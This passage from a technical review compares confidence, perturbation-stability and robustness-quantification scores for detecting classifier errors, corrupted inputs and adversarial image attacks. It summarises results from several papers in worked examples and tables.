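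Now suppose a blur halves the effect of the noise and leaves the content's contribution unchanged. The first margin rises to 3.5, so the decision stands. The second falls to −0.5, and the decision flips to bird. Only the wrong decision flipped, even though the two photographs had identical logits. The redundancy condition rules out this difference, so it doesn't hold here, and stability can add information.

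The same blur does not correct an ordinary confident mistake. If the content of a clean bird photograph adds 3 to the margin for frog, perhaps because the bird is green and crouching, the blur has no noise to remove and the decision stays wrong.

Blurring an image affects noise more than content because noise varies from pixel to pixel, while most shapes span many pixels. The blur that Kalita and Singh used replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the noise in each pixel is independent, it partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls to about 64% of its original value. The contrast of a chessboard pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel falls to about a third. A large patch of uniform colour changes only at its edges.

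### Feature squeezing

The idea comes from research on detecting attacks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe that an attacker can choose among a huge number of slightly different versions of an image. A "squeezer" maps many of these versions to a single one, so the attacker has fewer to choose from. They used two kinds of squeezer, one that reduces the number of colour levels and one that smooths the image.

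A standard image file has 256 levels for each colour value. Cutting these to 8 puts the levels about 36 steps apart. If an attack raises every value by 2 steps, and the values are spread evenly, about 95% of them still round to the same level as before, which removes the attack's change to those values. The other 5% round to the next level, so their change grows from 2 steps to about 36. A badly chosen squeezer can therefore enlarge the attacker's change, a risk that *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) mentions in its review of such methods.

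The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on the squeezed one, and flags the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the bird and frog example, if we measure the difference by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities, it is 0.04 for the frog and 1.15 for the bird, so almost any threshold would flag only the bird. The same review describes a later variant by Liang and colleagues that tests label stability with a single transformation, flagging an image only if its class changes.

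*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, explains why Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers. Reducing the number of colour levels worked well against attacks that change many pixels slightly, but less well against those that change a few pixels a lot. For smoothing, they found a median filter more effective than a Gaussian blur or a plain average. A median filter discards an isolated extreme value, whereas an average spreads it over the neighbouring pixels. They also acknowledged that squeezing alone did not reliably protect a classifier, so they concentrated on detection.

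### Noise and other corruptions

Feature squeezing is meant to detect altered images. Kalita and Singh instead tested whether the same kind of check can find wrong decisions on noisy images. They used CIFAR-10-C, a collection that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The classifiers were the 14 networks that others had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

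Over all corruptions and severities together, the consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly behind the maximum softmax probability at 0.835 and entropy at 0.837. But the result depended strongly on the type of corruption. The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four types of noise, but was worse by about 0.04 on blurred images. On weather effects and digital corruptions, it was close to the logit margin or worse.

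The four types of noise were Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a picture taken in poor light), speckle noise (which is stronger in bright areas) and impulse noise (which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values). Of the six perturbations, the blur was the most useful on noisy images. A score based on the blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Picking the best of six perturbations after seeing the results inflates its score slightly, but is unlikely to account for the 0.125 difference. The blur also has the strongest theoretical justification of the six, because it removes noise. It probably can't help in the same way with an image that is already blurred, which has little fine detail left to smooth away.

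The networks were also most over-confident on noise, where their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38 on average. To see whether the two findings were connected, Kalita and Singh measured how much the AUROC rose when a detector used label stability and confidence deviation as well as confidence. The AUROC rose by 0.13 on noise, and across the 19 corruption types it tended to rise more where the networks were more over-confident, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

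This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the 19 corruption types fall into families of similar corruptions, so they aren't 19 independent tests. Several of the highest values come from the noise family. A user also can't measure over-confidence on new images without their true labels.

A second experiment found no benefit. Kalita and Singh tested the four convolutional networks, with frozen weights, on CIFAR-10 images altered by their own versions of six corruptions. The consistency score reached 0.737, compared with 0.815 for the maximum softmax probability. Adding label stability and confidence deviation to a detector based on confidence and the margin left its AUROC at 0.814. These results average over all six corruptions, so stability may still have helped on noise, as it did on CIFAR-10-C.

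### The gain does not carry over to unseen corruptions

The gain of 0.13 came from a detector trained on labelled examples of the same corruption it was tested on. The detector is a logistic model that takes a weighted sum of the confidence and stability scores and converts it to a probability that the decision is correct. Someone who deploys a classifier usually has no labelled examples of future corruption, so Kalita and Singh also learned the weights from other data.

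| Data used to learn the weights | Change in AUROC on noise from adding stability |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including the other types of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| All families of corruption except noise | +0.002 |

When the detector was trained on the other corruption families and tested on blur, adding stability lowered its AUROC by 0.046. When digital corruptions were held out in the same way, the drop was 0.012.

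The learned weights explain most of this. Stability adds almost nothing to confidence on clean images, so a detector trained on them gives stability little weight and still relies mainly on confidence when images are noisy. A detector trained on noisy images gives stability a large weight, which is too large for images where flips are only weakly related to errors.

The consistency score beat the margin on all four types of noise, even though it has no weights to learn from labelled noise. Kalita and Singh conclude that stability features help only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled, which is true of the combined detector but a little too strong for stability in general. An operator who knows that a camera produces grainy pictures at night could switch to a blur-based score after dark without labelling any pictures. The operator would need to know what kind of corruption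 is present, because using the consistency score for every image would give slightly worse results overall.

Stability is also a poor way to detect that the data have changed. In a test of alarms for shifted data, Kalita and Singh chose each alarm's threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on shifted and unshifted data, so guessing scores 0.5. An alarm based on the maximum softmax probability scored 0.94, and one based on the margin scored 0.91. The alarm based on label stability scored 0.76, and the one based on the consistency score reached 0.72.

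The consistency score was also worse than the maximum softmax probability for estimating a network's accuracy on unlabelled corrupted images. One method sets a cut-off on clean, labelled images so that the share of images scoring above it equals the network's accuracy. The share of corrupted images above the same cut-off is the estimate. On average, the estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and 12.4 with the consistency score, which is worse than using the network's mean confidence as the estimate (9.1).

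A network's average stability on clean images also doesn't show how well it will cope with corrupted ones. Among the thirteen mixed models, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on corrupted images almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and average consistency added nothing to the prediction. Consistency had a correlation of 0.79 with how much better networks did on corrupted images than their clean accuracy suggested, but most of that was due to one badly calibrated network. Without that network, and with a slightly different fit, the correlation fell to 0.19.

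### Detecting an attack

Stability has its clearest advantage on images that somebody has altered on purpose. Kalita and Singh used a standard attack called projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps that increase the network's error while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance, called the budget, of its original value. They attacked 500 test images per run on the 14 networks, with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. They did not design the attack to evade any detector.

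The table gives the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones. An image's features are the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits, and feature displacement is how far they move under the six perturbations. The Mahalanobis score doesn't use perturbations. It measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, adjusted for how spread out the training features are.

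| Score | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, added noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment. Feature displacement, computed from the same altered copies, did better still. Attacks apparently show up more clearly in the movement of features than in the predicted classes and top probabilities.

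Confidence is still informative here, but in reverse. Its AUROC of 0.023 at the largest budget means it ranks the images almost perfectly backwards, because the attack makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class. Flagging the most confident images would give 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98 for the three budgets. A fairer comparison at the smallest budget is therefore 0.83 for consistency against 0.63 for reversed confidence. At the largest, reversed confidence scores higher than everything else in the table. It would still make a poor detector, because an attack that stopped as soon as the class changed would leave the confidence low. It would also reject the most trustworthy decisions on ordinary images.

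The row for added noise supports the smoothing explanation. Adding a little more noise doesn't remove the attacker's pattern, and at the two larger attack budgets the attacked images were more stable under added noise than the clean ones. Larger budgets also weakened the full consistency score, probably because a stronger attack gives the wrong class a margin too wide for mild perturbations to reverse.

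Like smoothing, mirroring an image can help detect attacks. Bahat and colleagues compared a classifier's probabilities for an image with those for its mirror image, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The divergence between the two separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC close to 1, whether the attack targeted a particular wrong class or any wrong class. Mirroring keeps all the fine detail, but the attacker's pattern is tuned to the original orientation and seems to lose much of its effect when reversed. When the attack was set to produce more confident mistakes, the alteration hardly grew and the divergence's AUROC stayed close to 1, but softmax confidence became a much worse detector.

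An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade such checks, but most of these attacks then failed to change the class in Kalita and Singh's experiments, and those that Bahat and colleagues studied needed visible distortion.

### Ranking errors is a different task

A good attack detector may not be good at finding errors, because a network may still classify an attacked image correctly and can misclassify a clean one. On ImageNet, the mirror test's divergence detected attacks almost perfectly but beat confidence by only 0.010 at finding natural errors. Bahat and colleagues therefore kept the simple divergence for attacks and used their trained detector for natural errors.

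Kalita and Singh measured error ranking on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with the smallest budget. The result was 0.87 for the consistency score and 0.32 for the maximum softmax probability. Most errors in such a mixture probably come from the attack, so ranking errors is nearly the same task as detecting attacks. The result therefore doesn't suggest that stability also found the natural errors.

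On attacked images alone, the tasks differ, because the score must pick out the few decisions that stayed correct. In tests on four of the networks with a budget of 4, the consistency score did this with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for confidence. But the attack changed about 98% of the predictions, so each run had only a handful of correct decisions.

Another case is a picture that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so every possible answer is wrong. Kalita and Singh tested how well each score separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-100 objects, using the same networks. The consistency score did worse than confidence on both, with 0.841 against 0.890 for the house numbers and 0.844 against 0.853 for the objects. Unexpectedly, the score based on added noise alone reached 0.910 on the house numbers. It did much worse than the full consistency score against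 attacks, so a perturbation that exposes one kind of problem may miss another.

### Failure detection under realistic shift

Hospitals and factories face changes that are messier than added noise, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients. For these changes, the evidence doesn't single out stability as the better signal. *FailCatcher* (Steinmetz et al., 2026) provides a benchmark and software for finding errors in medical image classification. The benchmark covers eight collections of small medical images and adds test images from elsewhere, including abdominal scans, tissue samples and skin photographs from an outside centre. The software also supports tests on artificially corrupted images.

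One score in the benchmark measures stability directly, as the standard deviation of the predictions over randomly altered copies of an image. Others include softmax confidence, the disagreement among five networks trained on different parts of the data, and the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. According to Kalita and Singh, no score in the benchmark was best in every setting. This fits the CIFAR-10-C results, in which the best score changed with the type of corruption.

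Plain confidence can remain competitive even when a shift in the inputs greatly worsens a classifier's performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested classifiers for images from inside the throat and digestive tract. When the images came from different equipment, the digestive-tract model's AUROC, which measures how well it separates the classes, fell from 0.994 to 0.723. The study also compared scores for deciding which cases to leave unanswered, using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Under a shift in image resolution, the entropy of an ensemble of networks reached 0.786 and the confidence of a single network reached 0.779, a small gain for several times the computation. An ensemble varies the network rather than the image, so this comparison tests an alternative to stability scores.

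Stability did better on chest X-rays. *SpatialUQ* (2026) tested a score based on the spatial consistency of a network's outputs on 25,596 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health test set. The score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.784. A score that treated low confidence as a warning reached 0.378, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the network was, if anything, more confident when it failed.

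However, the test counted an X-ray as a failure if it was in the worst quarter by Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, rather than if its predicted class was wrong. Among wrong predictions, the confident ones get the worst Brier scores, so this definition may put confidence at a disadvantage. The test also was not designed around a change of hospital or equipment. Of the scores built on altered copies, the entropy score gave the same value for every X-ray, so it could not rank them.

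The broadest recent gains under shift come from the method in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which measures how typical an image's features are for the predicted class, without perturbing the image. The argument for it resembles the one for smoothing. Confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of features, so the features can change in many ways without changing it, and some of those changes may be signs of an error.

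Across five networks, the method matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data, measured by the area under the error curve after correction for accuracy. By AUROC it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were greatest where confidence ranked errors worst, much as the benefit of stability on CIFAR-10-C rose with over-confidence. Unlike the combined detector of Kalita and Singh, the method needed no labelled examples of the shift, because all its settings came from ordinary data. That makes it a harder baseline than softmax confidence for stability scores to beat on shifted images. It may also need less computation than stability scores, since it doesn't require running the network on altered copies.

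## Does robustness help when training data are scarce or shifted?

Robustness quantification changes the model's probabilities rather than the input. When training data are both scarce and shifted, it usually ranks the reliability of predictions better than confidence does, at least for the simple models and small tabular datasets tested so far. With more and cleaner training data, which measure ranks better depends on the kind of model.

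A model's probability estimates are rough when training data are scarce. Suppose a medical classifier was trained on data from 25 patients with a certain disease, one of whom had a rash. It may put the chance of a rash in that disease at 4%, but if one more of those patients had happened to have a rash, the figure would be 8%. A prediction that changes when this figure doubles deserves less trust than one that doesn't, even if the classifier assigns both the same confidence. Shifted data cause a similar problem, because an estimate that is right for one hospital may be wrong for another.

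### How much error could a prediction survive?

Researchers often divide uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, because two patients with identical records can have different diseases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from errors in the model, which may be caused by too little training data, a wrong assumption or data from a different setting.

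Uncertainty quantification estimates how much uncertainty there is. Detavernier and De Bock argue that epistemic uncertainty is very hard to estimate, because the training data don't show how much the data the classifier is later used on will differ from them. Robustness quantification avoids this estimate and instead measures how large the error in the model could be before a particular prediction changes.

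A robustness value alone doesn't give the chance that a prediction is wrong. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the load that a bridge will bear without knowing how heavy the traffic will be, but that limit doesn't show whether the bridge is safe on a given road. If the model's error is smaller than the robustness value, the model predicts the same class as a perfect model would, but even a perfect model makes some mistakes because of aleatoric uncertainty.

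### The global measure

The original method needs a generative classifier, which learns the joint probability p(c, f) of every combination of a class c and a set of features f. For a new case, the classifier picks the class with the highest p(c, f) given the observed features. Its confidence is that probability divided by the sum of p(c, f) over all classes.

Detavernier and De Bock replace a share ε of the learned distribution p with an arbitrary distribution p*:

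p′ = (1 − ε) × p + ε × p*

Statisticians call this ε-contamination. The global robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of p* lets another class draw level. Let p₁ and p₂ be the highest and second-highest joint probabilities for the observed features. The derivation has four steps:

1. The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the observed features combined with the runner-up class.
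2. The predicted class then has probability (1 − ε)p₁, and the runner-up has (1 − ε)p₂ + ε.
3. These are equal when (1 − ε)(p₁ − p₂) = ε.
4. Writing D for the gap p₁ − p₂ and solving for ε gives

ε = D/(1 + D)

The value can't exceed one half, because D can't exceed 1. The table applies the formula to two invented inputs for which a classifier predicts class A over class B.

| | Common input | Rare input |
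|---|---|---|
| Joint probability with A | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| Joint probability with B | 0.004 | 0.00003 |
| Confidence in A | 75% | 91% |
| Gap, D | 0.008 | 0.00027 |
| Global robustness | 0.0079 | 0.00027 |

The rare input has higher confidence but lower global robustness than the common one. The gap D is the probability of the input multiplied by the difference between the two classes' conditional probabilities, which gives 0.016 × 0.5 for the common input and 0.00033 × 0.82 for the rare one. Under the model's probabilities, a training set of 1,000 cases would contain, on average, about 16 cases like the common input and a third of a case like the rare one. The model's 91% confidence in the rare case therefore comes almost entirely from what it has learned about other inputs, and a tiny error in how it assigns probability could reverse the decision.

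However, a rare input isn't always hard to classify. A patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may have an obvious disease, and the global measure would still give the diagnosis a low value.

### The local measure and its origins

An older approach perturbs each of the model's parameters instead of the joint distribution as a whole. It goes back to *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014), which studied how far a model's parameters could be off before its most probable answer changed.

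Their main example has two abstract variables, which the weather can illustrate. The chance of rain is 0.45. The path is dry with probability 0.2 if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't. The most probable combination is no rain and a dry path, at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, followed by rain and a wet path, at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Moving any one or two of the three parameters by 0.06 doesn't change which combination is most probable. Moving all three by 0.06 can make rain and a wet path more probable, at 0.51 × 0.86 = 0.439, than no rain and a dry path, at 0.49 × 0.84 = 0.412. The two combinations tie when all three parameters move by 0.05 in the same directions. Testing parameters one at a time would therefore make the answer look more robust than it is.

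De Bock and colleagues found that this threshold correlated strongly with accuracy, both in recognising facial muscle movements from images and in classifying several public datasets. Between 2017 and 2020, de Campos and co-authors extended the approach to sum-product networks, which build a joint distribution from layers of sums and products, and to generative forests, a generative version of random forests. *Robust Analysis of MAP Inference in Selective Sum-Product Networks* (Villanueva Llerena and Mauá, 2019) presents the approach as a partial remedy for over-confidence in models with many parameters. Detavernier and De Bock introduced the name "robustness quantification" in 2025.

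The local measure is easiest to follow for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. It multiplies the probability of the class by the probability of each feature value in that class:

p(c, f) = p(c) × p(f₁|c) × … × p(f_N|c)

The local measure contaminates every one of these distributions by the same ε. In the worst case, each factor q of the predicted class falls to (1 − ε)q, and each factor q of a rival class rises to (1 − ε)q + ε. If t stands for ε/(1 − ε), a rival c draws level with the predicted class ĉ when

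(p(c) + t) × (p(f₁|c) + t) × … × (p(f_N|c) + t) = p(ĉ, f)

The local robustness is the ε at which the first rival does so. Suppose that two features produced the joint probabilities in the table:

- Common input: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 for A and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 for B.
- Rare input: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.01 for A and 0.4 × 0.0075 × 0.01 for B.

The local robustness is then about 0.058 for the common input and 0.018 for the rare one. The common input still scores higher, as under the global measure, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 29, so rarity affects the local measure less.

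The local value has no simple formula, but the left side of the equation grows steadily with ε, so a computer can find the tie by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Starting with the range from 0 to 0.5, ten halvings locate the tie to within 0.0005. Generative forests need a similar search with an optimisation at each step.

### A test on artificial data

In their 2025 experiments, Detavernier and De Bock generated artificial data to control the amount of training data and the shift. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on 25, 50 or 100 cases to predict one of three classes from four features. To create a shift, they drew the training data from a mixture of the test distribution and a random one, which made up 0%, 20% or 40% of the mixture. They repeated each of the nine combinations with 100 training sets and always tested on the same 1,000 cases.

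With 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness and uncertainty measures performed about equally well. As the training sets shrank or the shift grew, the accuracy curves for the five uncertainty measures fell. The curves for both robustness measures stayed relatively high, dropping considerably only with 25 cases and the largest shift, and varied less from one training set to another. The global robustness measure did best when the data were both scarce and shifted.

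The way Detavernier and De Bock generated the data may have favoured the global measure. Within each class, every feature took a preferred value 85% of the time, so the most common inputs mostly had clear classes. They then mixed in a random distribution with no such structure, which made up 30% of the result. This affected the rare inputs most, so their classes were often ambiguous. In real data, rare inputs may be no harder to classify than common ones.

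### Fourteen real datasets

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested naive Bayes and generative forests on 14 public datasets covering subjects such as credit, disease, solar flares and school results. Each dataset had between 148 and 3,000 cases and 7 to 29 features. They removed all continuous features because their measures work only with discrete ones.

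They compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures. Three of these use a single model: its confidence, the difference between its two highest class probabilities, and the entropy of its probabilities. With two classes, as in ten of the datasets, these three produce the same ranking. The other three use ten models, each trained on a random resample of the training data:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ten models' average prediction.
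- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between those two, which is large when the models disagree.

In the standard setting, the models trained on 60% of the cases, unless a dataset came with its own test set. In the harder setting, naive Bayes trained on only 50 cases, and each feature value in those cases had a 20% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. The measure of success was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The table compares the local measure with all seven others, with confidence, and with total uncertainty. The average differences are calculated from the published areas.

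| Setting | Best of all eight measures | Better than confidence | Average difference from confidence | Average difference from total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 | −0.007 | −0.010 |
| Generative forests, standard | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 | +0.049 | +0.017 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 corrupted cases | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 | +0.013 | +0.008 |

The two rows for naive Bayes support the idea that robustness helps more when the training data are poor. In the standard setting, the local measure had the highest area more often than any other measure. Where it won, it beat the best uncertainty measure by 0.005 on average, but on the other eight datasets it fell short by 0.024. In the harder setting, it was ahead both in the number of wins and on average.

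For generative forests, the local measure did much better than confidence even in the standard setting. The difference was largest on a dataset about whether students pass mathematics, where the local measure had an area of 0.962 and confidence had 0.777. Most of this gain doesn't require a robustness measure, because epistemic uncertainty reached 0.938 on the same data. But epistemic uncertainty requires training ten more models, while the local measure works with a single model.

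The local measure's worst result with naive Bayes was on SPECT Heart, a dataset of heart scans described by 22 features. Its area was 0.892 in the standard setting, compared with 0.951 for aleatoric uncertainty, and it was also lower in the harder setting. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, it was lower in both settings.

The global measure was rarely competitive, and on SPECT Heart its area was only 0.574, lower than a random ranking would give. A perfect ranking has an area of about a(1 − ln a), where a is the classifier's accuracy, so the 0.951 implies an accuracy of at least 70%. Rejecting cases at random leaves the accuracy unchanged on average, which would give an area of at least 0.70. The global measure must therefore have rejected many correct predictions before wrong ones. The number of features doesn't explain this, because the global measure did well on the two student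 datasets, which have 29 features.

### How firm are these results?

The published areas have no error bars. In the standard setting, each comes from a single training-test split, and some test sets are small. Lymphography, for instance, has only about 59 test cases, and the local measure did better there by 0.002.

*Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) gives some idea of how much the results vary, because it tested naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets with five of the six uncertainty measures. The local measure was best on only four datasets, and it was best on all four again in 2026. On breast cancer and lymphography, it was best only in the later paper. The area for confidence on heart disease rose from 0.762 to 0.868, probably in large part because the test set contained different patients. Many of the gaps between measures are much smaller than this change.

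The results for the harder setting are somewhat steadier because they are averages over seven random draws. But they combine scarcity with shift, so they don't show how much each contributes. Detavernier and De Bock varied the two separately and published the curves for one dataset, on whether students pass a Portuguese course. The robustness measures' advantage grew as the data became scarcer and as the shift became larger, but the pattern was clearer for the shift.

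Detavernier and De Bock also tested an unusual kind of shift, in which they corrupted the training features and left the test cases clean. If a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 90% of the cases in a class, randomly flipping 20% of the values lowers this to 74%, so the classifier learns from weaker patterns than the real ones. When a hospital buys a new scanner, by contrast, the training data may be fine but the new data may differ from them, and the classifier may become over-confident. The experiments don't show whether robustness would help as much in that case.

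### Combining robustness with uncertainty

An input can have a clear class and still be rare, so robustness and uncertainty can each contain information that the other lacks. Detavernier and De Bock combined them by averaging positions in the two rankings:

h = w × (position by uncertainty) + (1 − w) × (position by robustness)

Both rankings start with the least reliable prediction. If a prediction ranks 10th by uncertainty and 40th by robustness, and the uncertainty ranking has a weight w of 0.7, its combined value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. The system rejects the predictions with the lowest combined values first. The weight w comes from the training data, and the 2026 version adjusts it by cross-validation to reduce overfitting.

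For naive Bayes in the standard setting, the combination beat both of its components on 4 of the 14 datasets with the local measure and on 8 with the global one. The paper reports more successes because it also counts ties, which usually occur when w is 0 or 1 and the combination is identical to one component. The global measure seems to be more useful in combination than alone, perhaps because it reflects how common an input is, while confidence and entropy do not. But only two of its eight successful combinations also beat every individual measure in the comparison.

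With generative forests, the combination beat both components on only two datasets with the local measure and one with the global measure. Of the 14 weights learned for the local measure, 12 were exactly 0 or 1. Detavernier and De Bock suspect overfitting. A forest may fit its training data so closely that it makes too few mistakes there to show which ranking is better. A badly chosen weight can also worsen results with naive Bayes. On the Portuguese data, the weight learned from the training cases excluded local robustness completely, although the best weight for the test cases would have relied on it almost entirely.

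A method can usefully reduce errors at a particular rejection rate while barely changing the area under the curve. In the 2025 paper, combining entropy with global robustness on breast cancer data raised the area only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, but more than halved the error rate with 10% of cases rejected. The test set had only about 270 patients, so this probably amounts to about three fewer mistakes.

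### Models that give only class probabilities

Most modern classifiers are discriminative. They estimate the probability of each class given the features, but not how common the features are, so the global formula D/(1 + D) doesn't apply to them. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, solved this by using a different kind of perturbation. It limits the factor by which the relative odds of any two events can change. If the model considers class A three times as likely as class B, the odds must change by a factor of three before the classes tie. The new measure is

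r = 1 − p₂/p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two highest class probabilities given the features. The probability of the input cancels out, so rarity no longer matters. The common and rare inputs in the earlier example have values of 0.67 and 0.90, which is the same order as their confidence.

With two classes, r ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, but with more classes the two rankings can differ. For a network with a softmax output, p₁/p₂ equals e to the power of the logit margin, so r ranks predictions exactly as the margin does. The results for the logit margin in the image experiments therefore also apply to r. On clean images, the margin was about as good as confidence.

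Lassance and De Bock tested r on tabular datasets with up to 45,312 cases, averaging over 15 random divisions of each. They plotted accuracy-rejection curves for gradient boosting, random forests, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and generative forests. In the examples they show, rejecting the predictions with the lowest r raised all four models' accuracy on the remaining predictions. They did not compare r with confidence.

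Lassance and De Bock compared r with the local measure for generative forests, and r did better. This is hard to reconcile with the results on the 14 datasets, where the local measure beat confidence with generative forests on nine of the ten two-class datasets. Confidence and r give the same ranking when there are two classes, so the local measure also beat r on those nine. Lassance and De Bock suggest that the earlier findings may have depended on naive Bayes or on discrete features. Naive Bayes can't be the whole explanation, since the nine wins came from forests. Continuous features are a more plausible cause, because most of the new datasets contain many of them, but no one has tested this directly.

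Lassance and De Bock also warn that r can favour over-confident predictions, and they recommend calibrating the model first. Temperature scaling wouldn't change the ranking within one model, because it divides every logit margin by the same number, but it could matter when comparing values between two models.

### Choosing among classifiers

Lassance and De Bock propose using r mainly for such comparisons. In dynamic classifier selection, a system chooses which of several trained models to use for each new case. They start with the two models that are most accurate on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. The system uses the more accurate model unless the other's robustness is more than t times as high. If t is 2, and the more accurate model has a robustness of 0.3 and the other 0.9, the ratio is 3 and the system switches.

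They tried two ways of choosing t. The direct method picks the value that gives the whole system the highest validation accuracy. The indirect method compares the two models only on the cases above each possible threshold and picks the value at which the second model has the largest advantage over the first.

The test used gradient boosting, random forests and XGBoost on 15 datasets. To create a shift, Lassance and De Bock gave random labels to some of the training and validation cases. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method beat the single model with the best validation accuracy. The figures in brackets are the average changes in accuracy over all 15 datasets, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. META-DES is an established method that judges the models by their performance on similar validation cases.

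| Share of labels corrupted | Direct method | Indirect method | META-DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 (−0.02) | 11 (+0.03) | 10 (−0.22) |
| 5% | 9 (+0.10) | 12 (+0.04) | 6 |
| 10% | 10 (+0.11) | 12 (+0.02) | 6 |
| 20% | 11 (+0.25) | 11 (+0.09) | 8 (−0.22) |

Both robustness methods beat the single model on most datasets, but by very little. With clean labels, the direct method was slightly worse than the single model on average, mainly because of one spoken-vowel recognition dataset. The random forest was clearly the best model there, with an accuracy of 95.6%, and switching away from it lowered the accuracy to 94.2%. META-DES fell further, to 92.6%.

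The direct method's average gain grew with the share of corrupted labels, which fits the pattern on the 14 datasets, but it was only a quarter of a percentage point even with a fifth of the labels corrupted. Lassance and De Bock did not try the same switching rule with confidence in place of r, so their results don't show that robustness was responsible for the gain. On two-class data, r and confidence give the same ranking within each model, so the two versions of the rule might well make similar choices.

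## Why can a stable decision still be wrong?

A stable decision can be wrong because stability means only that the classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture never flips, but if cats are one of ten equally common classes in the test set, it is wrong 90% of the time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust to input changes of any size.

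A trained classifier can make stable but wrong decisions for some inputs. This can happen when the training data contain few examples of a class, when the classifier relies on a feature that perturbations leave intact, when it ignores changes that alter the true class, or when an input is far from all the training data.

### The consistency-accuracy gap

Kalita and Singh compare the stability of a whole classifier with its accuracy. Their consistency-accuracy gap is

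CAG = accuracy − mean consistency score

where the consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. The same gap can be written as

CAG = (1 − mean consistency score) − (1 − accuracy) = mean instability − error rate

The gap is therefore negative whenever the error rate is higher than the mean instability, which is usually the case because mild perturbations change little. Across 28 combinations of frozen network and dataset, the mean instability ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, and the gap was negative in all 28. The table gives averages, calculated from the published values, for the four frozen convolutional networks.

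| Dataset | Accuracy | Label stability | Mean consistency score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.975 | −0.022 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.974 | −0.057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.913 | 0.923 | −0.060 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 0.633 | 0.923 | 0.937 | −0.304 |

The networks misclassified about 37% of the retinal scans and about 14% of the CIFAR-10 images, yet their decisions were slightly more stable on the scans. The three frozen vision transformers performed similarly on the scans, with an average accuracy of 0.61 and a label stability of 0.93.

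Many of the wrong decisions must have been stable. The ResNet-18, for example, had an error rate of 37.1%, but only 8.7% of its perturbation tests on the scans flipped a decision. Even if only wrong decisions had flipped, they would have stayed the same in 77% of their tests, or 72% excluding the rotation, which had no effect on these scans.

A gap close to zero doesn't mean that a classifier is good, because its instability and error rate may both be high. Kalita and Singh retrained the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and kept dropout on during testing. With 90% of the features switched off, accuracy fell to 0.429 and the consistency score to 0.477. The gap between them was −0.048, which counts as "balanced" under their usual tolerance of 0.05.

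The consistency score can also stay high when a classifier is under-trained. Kalita and Singh stopped training another final layer after 50 steps, when its accuracy was 0.793 and its mean confidence was 0.255. A fully trained layer reached an accuracy of 0.921 and a mean confidence of 0.963. The under-trained layer made 2.6 times as many errors, but its consistency score was 0.945, close to the fully trained layer's 0.955. The under-trained layer's probabilities were so evenly spread that a perturbation could hardly change the highest one. The published scores imply that its average confidence deviation was 0.019, lower than the fully trained layer's 0.033.

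### Classes that are rare in the training data

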